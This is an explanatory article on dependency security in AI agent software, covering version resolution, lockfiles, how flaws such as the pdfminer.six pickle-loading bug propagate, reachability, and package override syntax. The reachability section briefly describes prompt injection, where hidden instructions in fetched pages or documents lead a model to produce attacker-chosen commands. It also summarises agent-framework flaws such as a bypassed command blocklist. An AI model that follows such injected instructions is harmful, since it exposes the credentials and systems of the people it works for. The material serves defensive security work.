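# Open-source dependency security in AI agent software and the use of package overrides

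## Packages, dependency trees and what agent software installs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and ordinary code carries them out. That code depends largely on open-source packages, most of which are installed because other packages need them, not because the agent's developers chose them. Dependency security means keeping flawed or malicious code out of these indirect dependencies. One of its tools is the package override, a rule in a project's own configuration that substitutes a different version of a package for the one other packages require. Developers usually write an override when an indirect dependency has a known flaw and the packages that depend on it still require the flawed version.

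### Packages and version ranges

A package is reusable code published under a name and a version number. Developers publish a package by uploading it to a registry, a server from which other people's projects can download it. JavaScript developers mostly use the npm registry, and Python developers use PyPI. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025), a study of how npm projects declare versions, reports that the npm registry held more than 3 million packages and 25 million releases in September 2024. A package manager is a program that downloads and installs packages. The standard one for JavaScript is also called npm, while Python has several, including pip and the newer uv, from the company Astral.

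A project lists the packages it uses in a configuration file, such as package.json for npm or pyproject.toml for Python. These are its direct dependencies. The packages that those depend on, at every level below, are its transitive dependencies. All these packages and the links between them form the dependency tree (strictly a graph, since two branches can meet at the same package). npm packages tend to be tiny and to reuse one another heavily, so an npm project commonly has orders of magnitude more transitive dependencies than direct ones, as He and colleagues note.

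When a developer adds a package, npm by default records a range of acceptable versions instead of a single one. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* defines the numbering convention that these ranges depend on. A version has three parts, major.minor.patch. The maintainer raises the patch number for a bug fix, the minor number for a new feature that breaks nothing, and the major number for a change that can break existing users' code. In npm's notation, ^1.2.0 accepts versions from 1.2.0 to just below 2.0.0, and ~1.2.0 accepts versions from 1.2.0 to just below 1.3.0. Python developers write ranges with comparison signs, such as >=1.2.0,<2. Declaring one exact version is called pinning.

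The convention allows anything to change at any time in versions below 1.0.0, so npm's caret is stricter for them, and ^0.10.0 excludes 0.11.0 and later. No registry checks that a patch release contains only bug fixes, and studies that He and colleagues cite found packages that break the convention's rules.

### Resolution in a small agent project

Take an invented project, triage-agent, which reads incoming support mail and looks things up on the web. Its developers name two direct dependencies, model-client ^2.1.0 and web-tools ^1.4.0. The registry offers the following:

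| Package | Versions available | Requirements of the newest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| model-client | up to 2.3.0 | http-lib ^3.0.0 |
| web-tools | up to 1.6.2 | http-lib ^3.2.0, html-parser ~0.9.2 |
| http-lib | up to 3.4.1, and 4.0.0 | none |
| html-parser | up to 0.9.5 | none |

During resolution, the package manager turns these ranges into exact versions. It picks the newest versions of model-client and web-tools that the project allows, 2.3.0 and 1.6.2, then reads their requirements. It can't use http-lib 4.0.0 because both packages' ranges end before that version. Version 3.4.1 is in both ranges, so both packages can share one copy. Adding html-parser 0.9.5 completes the tree, which contains the two packages the developers chose and two more that those packages require.

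npm then writes the outcome to a lockfile. Each entry for a package from the registry holds the exact version, the address of the download and a hash (a fingerprint computed from the downloaded file), according to npm's *package-lock.json* reference page. At the next installation npm compares the lockfile with the ranges in package.json. If the locked versions still fit, npm installs exactly those, even where newer ones exist. If a developer has changed a range so that a locked version no longer fits, the range wins and npm resolves again.

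If http-lib 3.4.2 comes out the next morning, a colleague who installs triage-agent with the lockfile still gets 3.4.1, but someone who installs it from the same package.json without the lockfile gets 3.4.2. The package manager uses only the lockfile of the project at the top of the tree. If another project installs triage-agent as a dependency, the package manager ignores triage-agent's lockfile and resolves its version ranges again.

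### When two packages need incompatible versions

Suppose web-tools 1.7.0 is then released and requires http-lib ^4.0.0, while the latest model-client still requires ^3.0.0. No version of http-lib satisfies both. He et al. call this by its usual name, the diamond problem, after the shape of the dependency graph.

npm gets round it by installing both copies. The first goes at the top level, where any package can find it, and the second goes in a private folder under the package that needs it:

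```
triage-agent
├── model-client 2.3.0
├── http-lib 3.4.1
├── html-parser 0.9.5
└── web-tools 1.7.0
    └── http-lib 4.0.0
```

Both packages work without errors. But if http-lib has a flaw that affects both major versions, the project has two copies to repair, and updating only the visible one leaves the other vulnerable. npm can also install duplicates when there is no version conflict. In an example from npm's documentation, version 1.0.3 of a package would satisfy both packages that use it, but npm also installs 1.9.9 because by default it prioritizes newer versions over fewer copies.

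A Python environment, by contrast, can hold only one version of each package, so the resolver has to find a single set of versions that satisfies every requirement. Astral's *Resolver internals* explains that uv picks a version for one package at a time, trying the newest first, and adds that version's requirements to the list. Suppose a Python edition of triage-agent has the same version ranges. uv picks model-client 2.3.0 and web-tools 1.7.0, finds that no version of http-lib fits both, records that the two are incompatible, and backtracks to an earlier web-tools. The installation succeeds with web-tools 1.6.2, which is not the newest version in the registry.

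If the developers had insisted on web-tools 1.7.0 or later, no set of versions would meet every requirement and the installation would fail. pip's *Dependency Resolution* shows the resulting error, ResolutionImpossible, with a list of the requirements that clash. It suggests remedies including loosening the project's own version ranges, asking package maintainers to loosen theirs, and using a different package.

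This difference affects security work in each language. A JavaScript project can always install the fixed version of a package but may still be running the flawed one elsewhere in its dependency tree. In Python, one cautious upper version limit, set by a package the developers may never have heard of, can block the fixed version altogether. An override removes that limit. Astral's *Resolution* recommends overrides as "a useful last resort" when the developer knows that the versions work together despite what the package declares.

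### The layers of an agent runtime

The agent runtime is the running program that calls a model, executes its tool calls and holds the credentials for both. *MalSkills* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious add-ons, describes a typical runtime as a model provider, an agent framework and orchestration logic, to which developers attach outside components. In terms of installation, there are five layers.

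| Layer | What it does | How it reaches the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model client | Sends prompts to the model provider and reads the replies | A package from npm or PyPI |
| Orchestration framework | Runs the loop of model calls and tool calls, manages memory, coordinates several agents | A package, or the developers' own code |
| Tool libraries | Do the work behind a tool call: fetch pages, parse files, query databases | Packages |
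| MCP servers | Offer tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools and data | Often a package with a dependency tree of its own, sometimes a remote service |
| Skills | Give the model written instructions and scripts for a particular job | A copied folder, which may list packages it needs |

Not every agent has all five. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a study of talks by practitioners, lists frameworks in industrial use, such as LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. But *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, found that none builds its runtime on a general framework of this kind. It advises developers to call the model provider's software kit directly, or to start from a kit that packages a complete coding agent. Those kits are also packages, so dropping the framework removes only one branch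 of the dependency tree.

Skills fit the package model least well. They have spread fast, and nine of the eleven coding agents now support them, more than support MCP. A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, that tells the model when to use the skill and which commands to run. It may also contain scripts, an installation script and a list of required npm or PyPI packages. Users install a skill by copying the folder into a directory that the agent reads, such as .claude/skills/, as *@skills* (2026) describes. Copying involves no dependency resolution, so no program compares version ranges or records a result. The scripts still run on the user's machine with the user's privileges. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) adds that skill authors publish without the lockfiles, update bots and automated checks that keep flawed versions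 out of mature package ecosystems.

A skill can also depend on things other than packages. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) models skills, packages and outside services such as MCP servers as one graph, because a skill may call another skill, which relies on a server, which has its own dependency tree. Conventional inventory tools work from lists of packages, so they miss links between skills and links to services. Some agents also bundle components. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin is a directory that can hold skills, MCP servers and hooks, so installing one plugin can add several kinds of component at once.

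### Known flaws and malicious releases

Two different things can be wrong with a package. The more common concern is a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that an attacker could exploit. When someone reports one, a database publishes an advisory, a public record of the affected versions and the earliest fixed version. Many advisories carry a CVE number, an identifier from the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Programs called scanners compare a project's dependency tree with these records. npm includes a scanner called npm audit, and the code-hosting company GitHub runs one called Dependabot, which uses GitHub's own Advisory Database.

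The cure for a vulnerability is to move to the fixed version, which can be harder than it sounds. GitHub's *Unlocking security updates for transitive dependencies with npm* works through a real case from March 2022, an advisory for every version of the cryptography package node-forge before 1.3.0. The example project had a single direct dependency, react-scripts, and node-forge sat four levels down:

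```
react-scripts 4.0.3
└── webpack-dev-server 3.11.1
    └── selfsigned 1.10.14
        └── node-forge 0.10.0
```

The fixed version of node-forge, 1.3.0, had been out since the day before the advisory. But selfsigned required node-forge ^0.10.0, the installed selfsigned was the newest that webpack-dev-server allowed, and react-scripts allowed exactly one version of webpack-dev-server. The only fix npm audit could offer was an upgrade to react-scripts 5.0.1, a breaking change. An override lets the project force npm to install node-forge 1.3.0 without changing the three packages above it in the tree, but it does not guarantee that selfsigned will still work.

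The other danger is a malicious release, a version containing code meant to harm whoever installs it. Projects often take in this code by updating. In the triage-agent example, suppose http-lib 3.4.1 has a vulnerability that the maintainers fix in 3.4.2. A month later, an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes 3.4.3, which copies any API keys it finds. A project that always installs the newest version in its range gets the fix and then the malicious code, while one frozen on 3.4.1 avoids the malicious code but stays vulnerable. Both releases are patches within ^3.0.0, so their version numbers don't show which one is malicious. An override to exactly 3.4.2 would have fixed the vulnerability and kept out the malicious release, but an override to 3.4.2 or later would have let in 3.4.3 at the next fresh resolution.

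He and colleagues cite the 2022 node-ipc incident as an example of a malicious update spreading through version ranges. They consider such updates rarer than vulnerabilities but arguably more worrying, because injected code can do damage immediately, while many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit.

GitHub also records the two dangers separately. It published 4,101 reviewed vulnerability advisories and 7,197 malware advisories in 2025, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. Malware advisories rose 69 percent from the year before because of large campaigns. These figures don't measure how many projects installed the packages.

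Malware advisories often list no fixed version. In describing its database, GitHub states that no version is safe and that users should remove the package. That advice is right for a package that was malicious from the start but too strong for a hijacked one, whose earlier releases may be safe. GitHub's page on *Dependabot malware alerts* allows for such cases, since an alert lists the affected versions and a patched version if one exists. Malware also tends to fall outside the CVE system, as GitHub (2022) explained when it began publishing these advisories, so a scanner that checks only for CVE numbers can miss a malicious package.

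GitHub also publishes malware advisories faster than vulnerability advisories. Its curators check a vulnerability advisory's package names, version ranges and severity before it can trigger an alert. Malware advisories go out without human review. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that a warning about a package that is stealing credentials can't wait days in a queue. Dependabot began alerting on malicious npm packages in March 2026, and GitHub extended the alerts to PyPI and other registries in July. Developers have to turn them on separately from the ordinary vulnerability alerts. An alert can come only after someone has recognised the release as malicious and the database has listed it, and by then a project that updates quickly may already have installed it.

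## How agent software inherits vulnerabilities

An agent inherits a vulnerability when any package in its dependency tree has one, even if the agent's developers don't know the package is there. The flaw stays in the agent until the fix has passed through every package in between. A flaw in pdfminer.six, a Python package that extracts text from PDF files, is a useful example because public records give dates for most of the steps.

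### From a PDF parser to an agent

Suppose the Python edition of triage-agent has to read PDF attachments. Its developers add pdfplumber, a package that pulls text and tables out of PDFs. pdfplumber in turn brings in pdfminer.six, which the developers never named and which uses release dates as version numbers:

```
triage-agent
└── pdfplumber 0.11.7
    └── pdfminer.six 20250506
```

A PDF can refer to character maps, which convert the codes in the file into letters. pdfminer.six keeps its maps in pickle files, a Python storage format that can run hidden code when a file is loaded. OSV's *GHSA-wf5f-4jwr-ppcp* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory in a public vulnerability database, explains that a malicious PDF could name a pickle file outside the package's folder and pdfminer.six would load it. Any code the attacker had put in that file would then run with all the permissions of the program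 that opened the PDF. In an agent runtime, that program may also hold the credentials for the model and the tools.

Finding the flaw probably took longer than any other step. The advisory lists every release before the fix as affected, the earliest from September 2014, but doesn't identify which release introduced the flaw. If the faulty code is that old, nobody reported it for eleven years.

A monitoring program had detected the fixed version, 20251107, on PyPI by 20:13 UTC on 7 November 2025, according to Red Hat's *python-pdfminer-20251107 is available* (2025). GitHub published the advisory about 40 minutes later. The US government's National Vulnerability Database published its own record, *CVE-2025-64512* (2025), three days after that.

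A project that depended directly on pdfminer.six, with a loose version range, could have installed the fix that evening. triage-agent depended on it through pdfplumber 0.11.7, which requires exactly version 20250506, so adding the fixed version to triage-agent's own requirements would only cause a resolution error. Socket's *pdfplumber*, a comparison of two releases, shows that pdfplumber 0.11.8 changed the requirement to exactly 20251107. Until that release came out, triage-agent's developers could wait, stop using pdfplumber, or write an override.

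The first fix was also incomplete. At 23:17 the same evening, GitHub published a second advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-f83h-ghpp-7wcc* (2025), disputing the first patch. It describes how a low-privileged user on a shared server could still take full control of the machine by exploiting the way pickle files are loaded. Debian's *CVE-2025-64512* attributes this second flaw, CVE-2025-70559, to the incomplete fix, and Debian's package tracker lists 20251230, released 53 days after the first fix, as the first version without it. A project that had promptly moved to pdfplumber 0.11.8 was stuck on 20251107, which has the second flaw, and needed another pdfplumber release.

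Other parent packages had to make their own changes. Unstructured, which parses documents, also limited which versions of pdfminer.six it would accept. The contributor lawrence-u10d removed the limit in *Remove pdfminer.six version constraint, bump dependencies to address high severity CVEs*, which the project approved on 5 January 2026, 59 days after the first fix. The change also repairs a test of invisible-text detection for pdfminer.six 20251230 and later, so the new version evidently behaved slightly differently from the old one.

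The last step is to update the agent itself. If triage-agent has a lockfile, it stays on the old pdfplumber until a developer updates that file, and deployed copies keep the old code until someone replaces them. A developer also has to hear about the flaw. Python's advisory database added an entry for the second flaw, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1761* (2026), only on 7 July 2026, more than six months after the fixed version was released. Until then, a scanner that relied on that database alone would not have reported the flaw.

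### Where the time goes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured similar delays in npm before agents became common. In *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees*, they reconstructed more than 50 million dependency trees from data up to the end of 2020. They found that 93 percent of vulnerabilities had entered the trees before anyone discovered them. For 87 percent, a fixed version was released before the flaw was publicly recorded. Even so, when updates eventually removed a vulnerable dependency, this took a year on average.

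*Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues, 2023) traced 458 npm vulnerabilities into about 200,000 dependent packages. Packages that installed a fixed version took more than six months on average to do so, and that average excludes the worst cases, which never installed one. Packages that accepted only patch updates missed about 30 percent of the fixes because maintainers had shipped those fixes in minor or major releases.

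So in npm, at least, the delay after disclosure has mostly come from waiting for packages further up the dependency tree to accept a fix that already exists. An override shortens this delay, but it requires a fixed version and does nothing about the years before a flaw is discovered. In the pdfminer.six case, an override to version 20251107 on the first evening would have fixed the first flaw but left the second open until the end of December.

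### The packages under agent frameworks

The more packages a tree contains, the more chances there are for a case like this. Javan Jafari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that installing one npm package means trusting about 80 others on average. *ADK Arena* (2026), an evaluation of agent development kits, counted 1,223 dependency specifications declared by 51 frameworks, or about 24 per framework. This count excludes transitive packages, whose number changes with the framework's version, the optional features a developer selects and the day of installation. Developers can print their own project's full tree with `npm ls --all` or `uv tree`.

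Of these specifications, 35 percent pin one exact version, as pdfplumber does. If a package pinned this way has a flaw, ordinary updates can't install the fix until the framework's maintainers publish a new release. Another 25.5 percent set no version limits, so an update can install even a new major version with breaking changes.

The frameworks also depend on one another. Fourteen of them depend on LangChain, one of the oldest, and five of those, including LangGraph, cannot be installed without it. In 74 percent of the links between frameworks, one framework's code imports another that its configuration files don't declare, so a scanner that reads only those files will miss the link. *ADK Arena* also estimates that a breaking change in pydantic, a library that checks whether data has the expected form, would affect 75 percent of the frameworks. A serious vulnerability in pydantic could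 presumably affect about as many.

MCP servers add more dependency trees, and some agents fetch these servers only at launch, outside the project's installation. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,060 servers collected from six online directories in the summer of 2025, excluding empty and duplicate projects. JavaScript accounts for 55 percent of them and Python for 38.3 percent. Many Python servers declare pydantic as a dependency, and many TypeScript servers declare its counterpart, zod, while axios and requests are popular for fetching data over the web. A flaw in any of these packages would appear in many servers at once. But pydantic and zod also reject malformed input, so their popularity prevents some flaws as well as concentrating risk. The study found the greatest concentration among Java servers, where the Spring framework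 dominates, but only 126 of the 8,060 servers use Java.

Guo and colleagues also found that 21.9 percent of the servers had gone more than a year without an update, and a neglected server is unlikely to get fixed versions of its dependencies. The figure is a little odd because their filtering rules exclude projects with no commits in the past 12 months. If the filter removed only some of the neglected servers, their share in the directories is higher than 21.9 percent.

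Servers can also inherit flaws from the kits developers use to build them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) places 11 of 24 flaws in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in these shared kits. One of the five, CVE-2025-66414 in the TypeScript kit, let a malicious web page reach an MCP server running on the user's machine. Finding the projects that use an affected server is harder than finding those that use an ordinary package, because projects have no standard file for listing their servers. The most common file name, mcp.json, appears in only 30.7 percent of the repositories that configure servers in a file, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

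### What studies of AI software have counted

The number of agents that contain a known flaw is harder to establish than the structure of their dependency trees. The closest survey, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models, most of which came from a review of research papers. These repositories hold code for building or running a model, not for an agent. An agent that runs a model on its own hardware is likely to need some of the same packages, such as PyTorch and transformers, but one that calls a hosted model often needs neither.

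The paper's best-known figure is that 75.8 percent of the repositories with a dependency file (25 of 33) allowed at least one vulnerable version. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of repositories with such a file as only 30, which would make the share 83 percent. The share of all 52 repositories is 48 percent, but the rest had no file to check.

Liu, Hu and colleagues counted a version range as vulnerable if any version in it was, even where a fresh installation would have picked a newer, fixed one. This raises their figure. Among exact versions, which don't have this ambiguity, 19.8 percent were vulnerable. The repository of the coding model StarCoder, for instance, pinned transformers 4.28.1, which had known flaws. The study also undercounts in some ways, because the researchers identified packages from import statements in the source code and checked versions in the configuration files,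 without examining the full dependency trees. Installing everything would have turned up transitive packages, and probably more flaws.

Half of the 890 vulnerabilities in the study's packages remained undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected release, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. This longer delay can't be treated as a property of AI software, because 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities are in TensorFlow, Django and Ansible. Django is a web framework and Ansible is a tool for configuring servers, and neither has any particular connection with language models.

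Only 9 of the 52 repositories (17.3 percent) had merged a change that addressed a vulnerability. The researchers searched for these changes by security keywords, so they would have missed routine upgrades that happened to remove a flaw. They found 100 changes in the nine repositories, 79 of which upgraded a dependency. Half of the upgrades came within 11 days of the release of the fixed version, and the slowest took 502 days.

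Two other studies examine agent software directly. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related tools. The advisories affect 133 packages, 84 of which exist mainly to run or coordinate language models. The most common flaws are familiar kinds: code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data (also the flaw in pdfminer.six). About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them, so there was no fixed version for an override to select.

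Shifat and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 100 advisories by a list of AI risks from OWASP, a software security foundation, and labeled 44 of them "Supply Chain". The label covers any risk from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, and not all 44 flaws were inherited from another package. One is a mistake in the code of spacy-llm itself, though any project that installs spacy-llm inherits it.

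The other study, *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, which Shen, Dai and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ASE in 2025, covers 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent applications. The root cause lay outside the application in only two cases, but the study's method would miss many inherited flaws. The researchers searched vulnerability databases for the applications' names, then looked through the applications' own advisories and bug reports. They would almost never find a flaw in a PDF parser this way, because people report it to the parser's maintainers. Shifat and colleagues' keyword search would miss it too, since the pdfminer.six advisory never mentions language models. Both studies measure the flaws that agent packages create and can pass on to their users, but neither gives a rate for the flaws that agents inherit from the general-purpose packages they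 depend on.

Shen and colleagues found that developers tried to fix 159 of the 221 vulnerabilities, taking a median of 11 days, but 43 remained exploitable afterwards. One was in PALChain, a LangChain module that runs Python code written by the model. LangChain's developers first blocked a list of dangerous commands. Security researchers found a way round the list, the developers extended it, and the researchers got round it again. The developers eventually moved the module into a separate package marked as experimental. A project that inherited the flaw could have installed each "fixed" version as it appeared and stayed vulnerable, like a project that installed the first fix for pdfminer.six.

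### Reachability

A scanner's alert means that a flawed package is present, but an attacker can exploit the flaw only if the program can run the faulty code on input the attacker influences. Security engineers call this condition reachability. Some research on dependencies uses the word in a weaker sense, where a package is reachable if a chain of dependencies leads to it. Every package in a dependency tree is reachable in this sense.

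Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the repositories used the faulty functions. Many probably didn't, or used them only on safe input. Packages tend to offer far more functions than any one project calls. The most common flaws in their data, 262 of the 890, allow denial of service, in which malformed input crashes or stalls a program. If a research team feeds TensorFlow only its own data, no outsider can supply that input.

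The first pdfminer.six flaw shows how much depends on the details. GitHub rated it 8.6 out of 10. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which MITRE's *CVE-2025-64512* includes, notes that a demonstration of the attack exists and that success would give the attacker total control, but that attackers can't readily automate it. The difficulty is that the attacker needs a malicious pickle file in a place that the PDF can name in advance. On Windows the PDF can point to a file on the attacker's own server. On Linux and macOS the file must already be on the victim's system, at a path the attacker knows. For triage-agent, the same alert could therefore mean quite different things:

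| How triage-agent handles attachments | Can a sender exploit the first flaw? |
| --- | --- |
| pdfplumber is installed, but no tool opens PDFs | No |
| On Linux, it opens PDFs but stores no other attachments | Only if the sender can plant a file some other way |
| On Linux, it saves every attachment in a fixed folder under its original name | Yes, if the sender knows or guesses the folder |
| On Windows, it opens PDFs and can reach outside file servers | Yes |

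To exploit the second flaw, an attacker needs a low-privileged account on the same machine. The flaw would matter a good deal on a shared server but very little in a container that runs only the agent.

The case for ignoring most alerts is weaker for agents than for most software, because an agent's job is often to fetch material from strangers and pass it to other programs. For example, triage-agent opens whatever arrives in the mail. An attacker can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model then follows. The model may write a command, database query or file path that suits the attacker, and the agent passes it to a tool. Of Shen and colleagues' 221 vulnerabilities, 52 arose because the application used the model's output as input to a tool without proper checks, which was the most common single cause.

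Two of the cases involve packages that other developers build agents on. LangChain had a component that read a website's sitemap, the file that lists its pages, and downloaded every page on the list. Without contacting the agent, an attacker who edited the sitemap could make the component fetch private pages from inside the company's network, or send it into an endless loop by having the sitemap list itself. LlamaIndex, another popular framework, had a search component that pasted the search text straight into a database query, so a crafted search could let an attacker run commands on the host machine.

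Agents also make reachability harder to check. In ordinary software, a developer or an analysis tool can often trace function calls to see whether any path leads to the faulty code. In an agent, part of that path runs through the model, which decides during each task which tool to call and with what text. Shen and colleagues point out that the same request can produce different tool inputs on different runs, which makes it difficult to test whether an attack would succeed. Shifat and colleagues found that GitHub's advisory records have no field showing whether a model's output can trigger a flaw.

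It is safest to assume that an attacker can influence anything the model writes and any file or page the agent fetches. If vulnerable code handles this material, developers should treat the flaw as reachable until they have shown that it isn't. Showing this takes time, and the result may no longer hold once the agent gets a new tool or saves attachments to a different folder. Installing the fixed version is often less work, if the packages that depend on it allow that version.

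## How an override changes the versions that are installed

An override works during resolution. It leaves the flawed package and the package that requires it as they are, and changes the version range that the package manager uses for the link between them. The package manager then picks a version that it would otherwise have rejected. Whether a project needs an override depends on where the fixed version lies relative to the ranges that other packages declare. The triage-agent project starts from this tree, drawn to show which package requires which:

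```
triage-agent
├── model-client 2.3.0
│   └── http-lib 3.4.1
└── web-tools 1.6.2
    ├── http-lib 3.4.1 (the same copy)
    └── html-parser 0.9.5
```

### A fix inside the declared range

Suppose http-lib 3.4.1 has a flaw and its maintainers fix it in 3.4.2. model-client accepts ^3.0.0 and web-tools accepts ^3.2.0, so both already allow the fixed version. Only the lockfile keeps the project on 3.4.1, and one command changes that:

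```
npm update http-lib
```

npm looks for the newest http-lib that both ranges allow, installs it and rewrites that entry in the lockfile. package.json stays the same.

```
triage-agent
├── model-client 2.3.0
│   └── http-lib 3.4.2
└── web-tools 1.6.2
    ├── http-lib 3.4.2 (the same copy)
    └── html-parser 0.9.5
```

In the Python edition, a developer would use uv's `--upgrade-package` option. Resolving again isn't enough because, as Astral explains, uv keeps a locked version until something requires an incompatible one or the developer asks for an upgrade.

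Tidelift's *Updating transitive dependencies* describes another method for npm, which is to install the fixed version as a direct dependency. If the version fits the other packages' ranges, npm places it at the top level, where they all share it. The developer can then uninstall it as a direct dependency, and the newer version often stays. An override to 3.4.2 would also produce the tree above, but the developers would then have an unnecessary rule to maintain.

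### A fix outside the declared range

Now suppose html-parser has a flaw that its maintainers fix only in 0.10.0. web-tools requires ~0.9.2, which ends just below that version. `npm update html-parser` does nothing, because 0.9.5 is already the newest version in the range. Adding html-parser 0.10.0 as a direct dependency appears to work, but npm then installs two copies:

```
triage-agent
├── html-parser 0.10.0
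├── model-client 2.3.0
│   └── http-lib 3.4.2
└── web-tools 1.6.2
    ├── http-lib 3.4.2 (the same copy)
    └── html-parser 0.9.5
```

triage-agent's own code would get the fixed copy, but web-tools, which parses pages written by strangers, would still get the flawed one. The developers need an override:

```json
{
  "dependencies": {
    "model-client": "^2.1.0",
    "web-tools": "^1.4.0"
  },
  "overrides": {
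    "html-parser": "0.10.0"
  }
}
```

When a developer next runs `npm install`, npm goes through these steps:

1. It reads the rules from the top-level project's package.json. It ignores any overrides in the packages it installs.
2. It picks web-tools 1.6.2 as before and reads that package's requirements. Each requirement is a link with a name and a declared range, here html-parser and ~0.9.2.
3. It looks for a rule that matches the link. This rule matches on the name alone, but a rule can also specify a parent package or a range. If no rule matches, the declared range stands.
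4. It uses the rule's version, 0.10.0, in place of ~0.9.2.
5. It checks the version in the lockfile against the new requirement. 0.9.5 fails, so npm selects 0.10.0 from the registry and reads the requirements of that version in turn.
6. It installs 0.10.0 and records it in the lockfile.

```
triage-agent
├── model-client 2.3.0
│   └── http-lib 3.4.2
└── web-tools 1.6.2
    ├── http-lib 3.4.2 (the same copy)
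    └── html-parser 0.10.0
```

Because of step 5, an override can add new packages to the tree. If html-parser 0.10.0 had a dependency that 0.9.5 lacked, npm would install that dependency too.

npm doesn't forget the declared range in step 4. The resolver code in AlonNavo and owlstronaut (2025), in *fix: resolve override conflicts and apply correct versions*, keeps both values for each link. It still checks the declared range for packages that arrive bundled inside another package's download, so an override doesn't change those. The lockfile also still lists ~0.9.2 among web-tools' requirements, a few lines away from an entry for html-parser 0.10.0. Without the rule in package.json, a reader would take this for an error.

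pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, records some overrides differently. A source-code comment in Aube, a tool that reads several lockfile formats, gives the example of a project that directly requires plist ^3.0.4 and has a rule replacing this with >=3.0.5. pnpm writes >=3.0.5 into the lockfile as the project's requirement. A program that compares the lockfile with package.json has to apply the override first, or it will wrongly conclude that the lockfile is out of date.

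Developers have to commit the new lockfile along with the override rule. In Bun, a JavaScript runtime with its own package manager, an ordinary installation checks most locked versions against the overrides and re-resolves any that conflict. But `bun install --frozen-lockfile`, the strict mode that teams tend to use on build servers, installs whatever the lockfile contains, according to Bun's *Overrides and resolutions*. If a developer added the rule without updating the lockfile, a build server in this mode would keep installing the flawed version.

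npm sometimes fails to apply a new rule to an existing lockfile. HeroDevs' *A guide to npm overrides*, from a company that sells support for outdated software, suggests deleting the lockfile as a last resort and keeping a backup. The backup matters because npm then resolves every package again, and versions that have nothing to do with the flaw may change.

### Two major versions and two rules

Some time later, triage-agent moves to model-client 2.3.1, which requires http-lib ~3.4.0, and web-tools 1.7.1, which requires exactly http-lib 4.0.0. No single version satisfies both, so npm installs two:

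```
triage-agent
├── model-client 2.3.1
│   └── http-lib 3.4.2
└── web-tools 1.7.1
    ├── http-lib 4.0.0
    └── html-parser 0.10.0
```

The html-parser rule still applies, because web-tools 1.7.1 still asks for ~0.9.2.

Then someone finds a flaw in both major versions of http-lib. The maintainers fix it in 3.5.0 and 4.0.1, and neither parent's range includes its fix. The rule `"http-lib": "4.0.1"` would clear the alert, but it would also give model-client a major version that its authors never wrote it for, and the agent might no longer be able to call its model. A rule for 3.5.0 would do the same to web-tools. Each major version needs its own rule:

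```json
"overrides": {
  "html-parser": "0.10.0",
  "http-lib@3": "3.5.0",
  "http-lib@4": "4.0.1"
}
```

npm compares the part after the @ with the range that a package declares. model-client's ~3.4.0 overlaps with 3, so the first http-lib rule applies to it, and web-tools' 4.0.0 falls under the second.

```
triage-agent
├── model-client 2.3.1
│   └── http-lib 3.5.0
└── web-tools 1.7.1
    ├── http-lib 4.0.1
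    └── html-parser 0.10.0
```

The developers could get the same tree by naming the parents instead:

```json
"overrides": {
  "html-parser": "0.10.0",
  "model-client": { "http-lib": "3.5.0" },
  "web-tools": { "http-lib": "4.0.1" }
}
```

The two forms behave differently when the project changes. If the developers add a third package that requires http-lib ~3.4.0, only the version rules cover it. However, a package that accepts >=3.0.0 overlaps with both version rules, and npm uses the first rule that matches, a design choice recorded in the notes of npm's *Open RFC Meeting* (2020). That package would get 3.5.0, although it would also have accepted 4.0.1.

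Python developers can't use two rules in this way. Python identifies imported modules by name, as *Why npm dependency trees are so big* (2026) explains, so model-client and web-tools would have to share one version of http-lib. An override would let the installation succeed, but one of the two packages would then run with the wrong major version of http-lib.

### Syntax in npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun

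The four main JavaScript package managers have similar override features, but they differ in where the rules are written and how much of the dependency tree the rules apply to. Yarn calls its rules "resolutions".

| | Where the rules go | Everywhere in the tree | Only under web-tools | Only for some declared ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| npm | `overrides` in package.json | `"html-parser": "0.10.0"` | `"web-tools": { "html-parser": "0.10.0" }` | `"http-lib@3": "3.5.0"` |
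| pnpm | `overrides` in pnpm-workspace.yaml | `"html-parser": "0.10.0"` | `"web-tools>html-parser": "0.10.0"` | `"http-lib@3": "3.5.0"` |
| Yarn | `resolutions` in package.json | `"html-parser": "0.10.0"` | `"web-tools/html-parser": "0.10.0"` | `"http-lib@npm:~3.4.0": "3.5.0"`, repeating the declared range exactly |
| Bun | `overrides` or `resolutions` in package.json | `"html-parser": "0.10.0"` | Any of the three forms above | `"http-lib@3": "3.5.0"` |

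If a package.json has both fields, Bun reads only `overrides`.

In npm, a rule under a parent applies to the parent's dependencies at any depth, according to npm's *package.json* reference page. In pnpm, Yarn and Bun, it applies only to what the parent itself requires. Suppose web-tools didn't use html-parser itself but required a package called page-cleaner, which did. The npm rule in the table would still work, but the pnpm, Yarn and Bun rules would have no effect unless the developers named page-cleaner as the parent.

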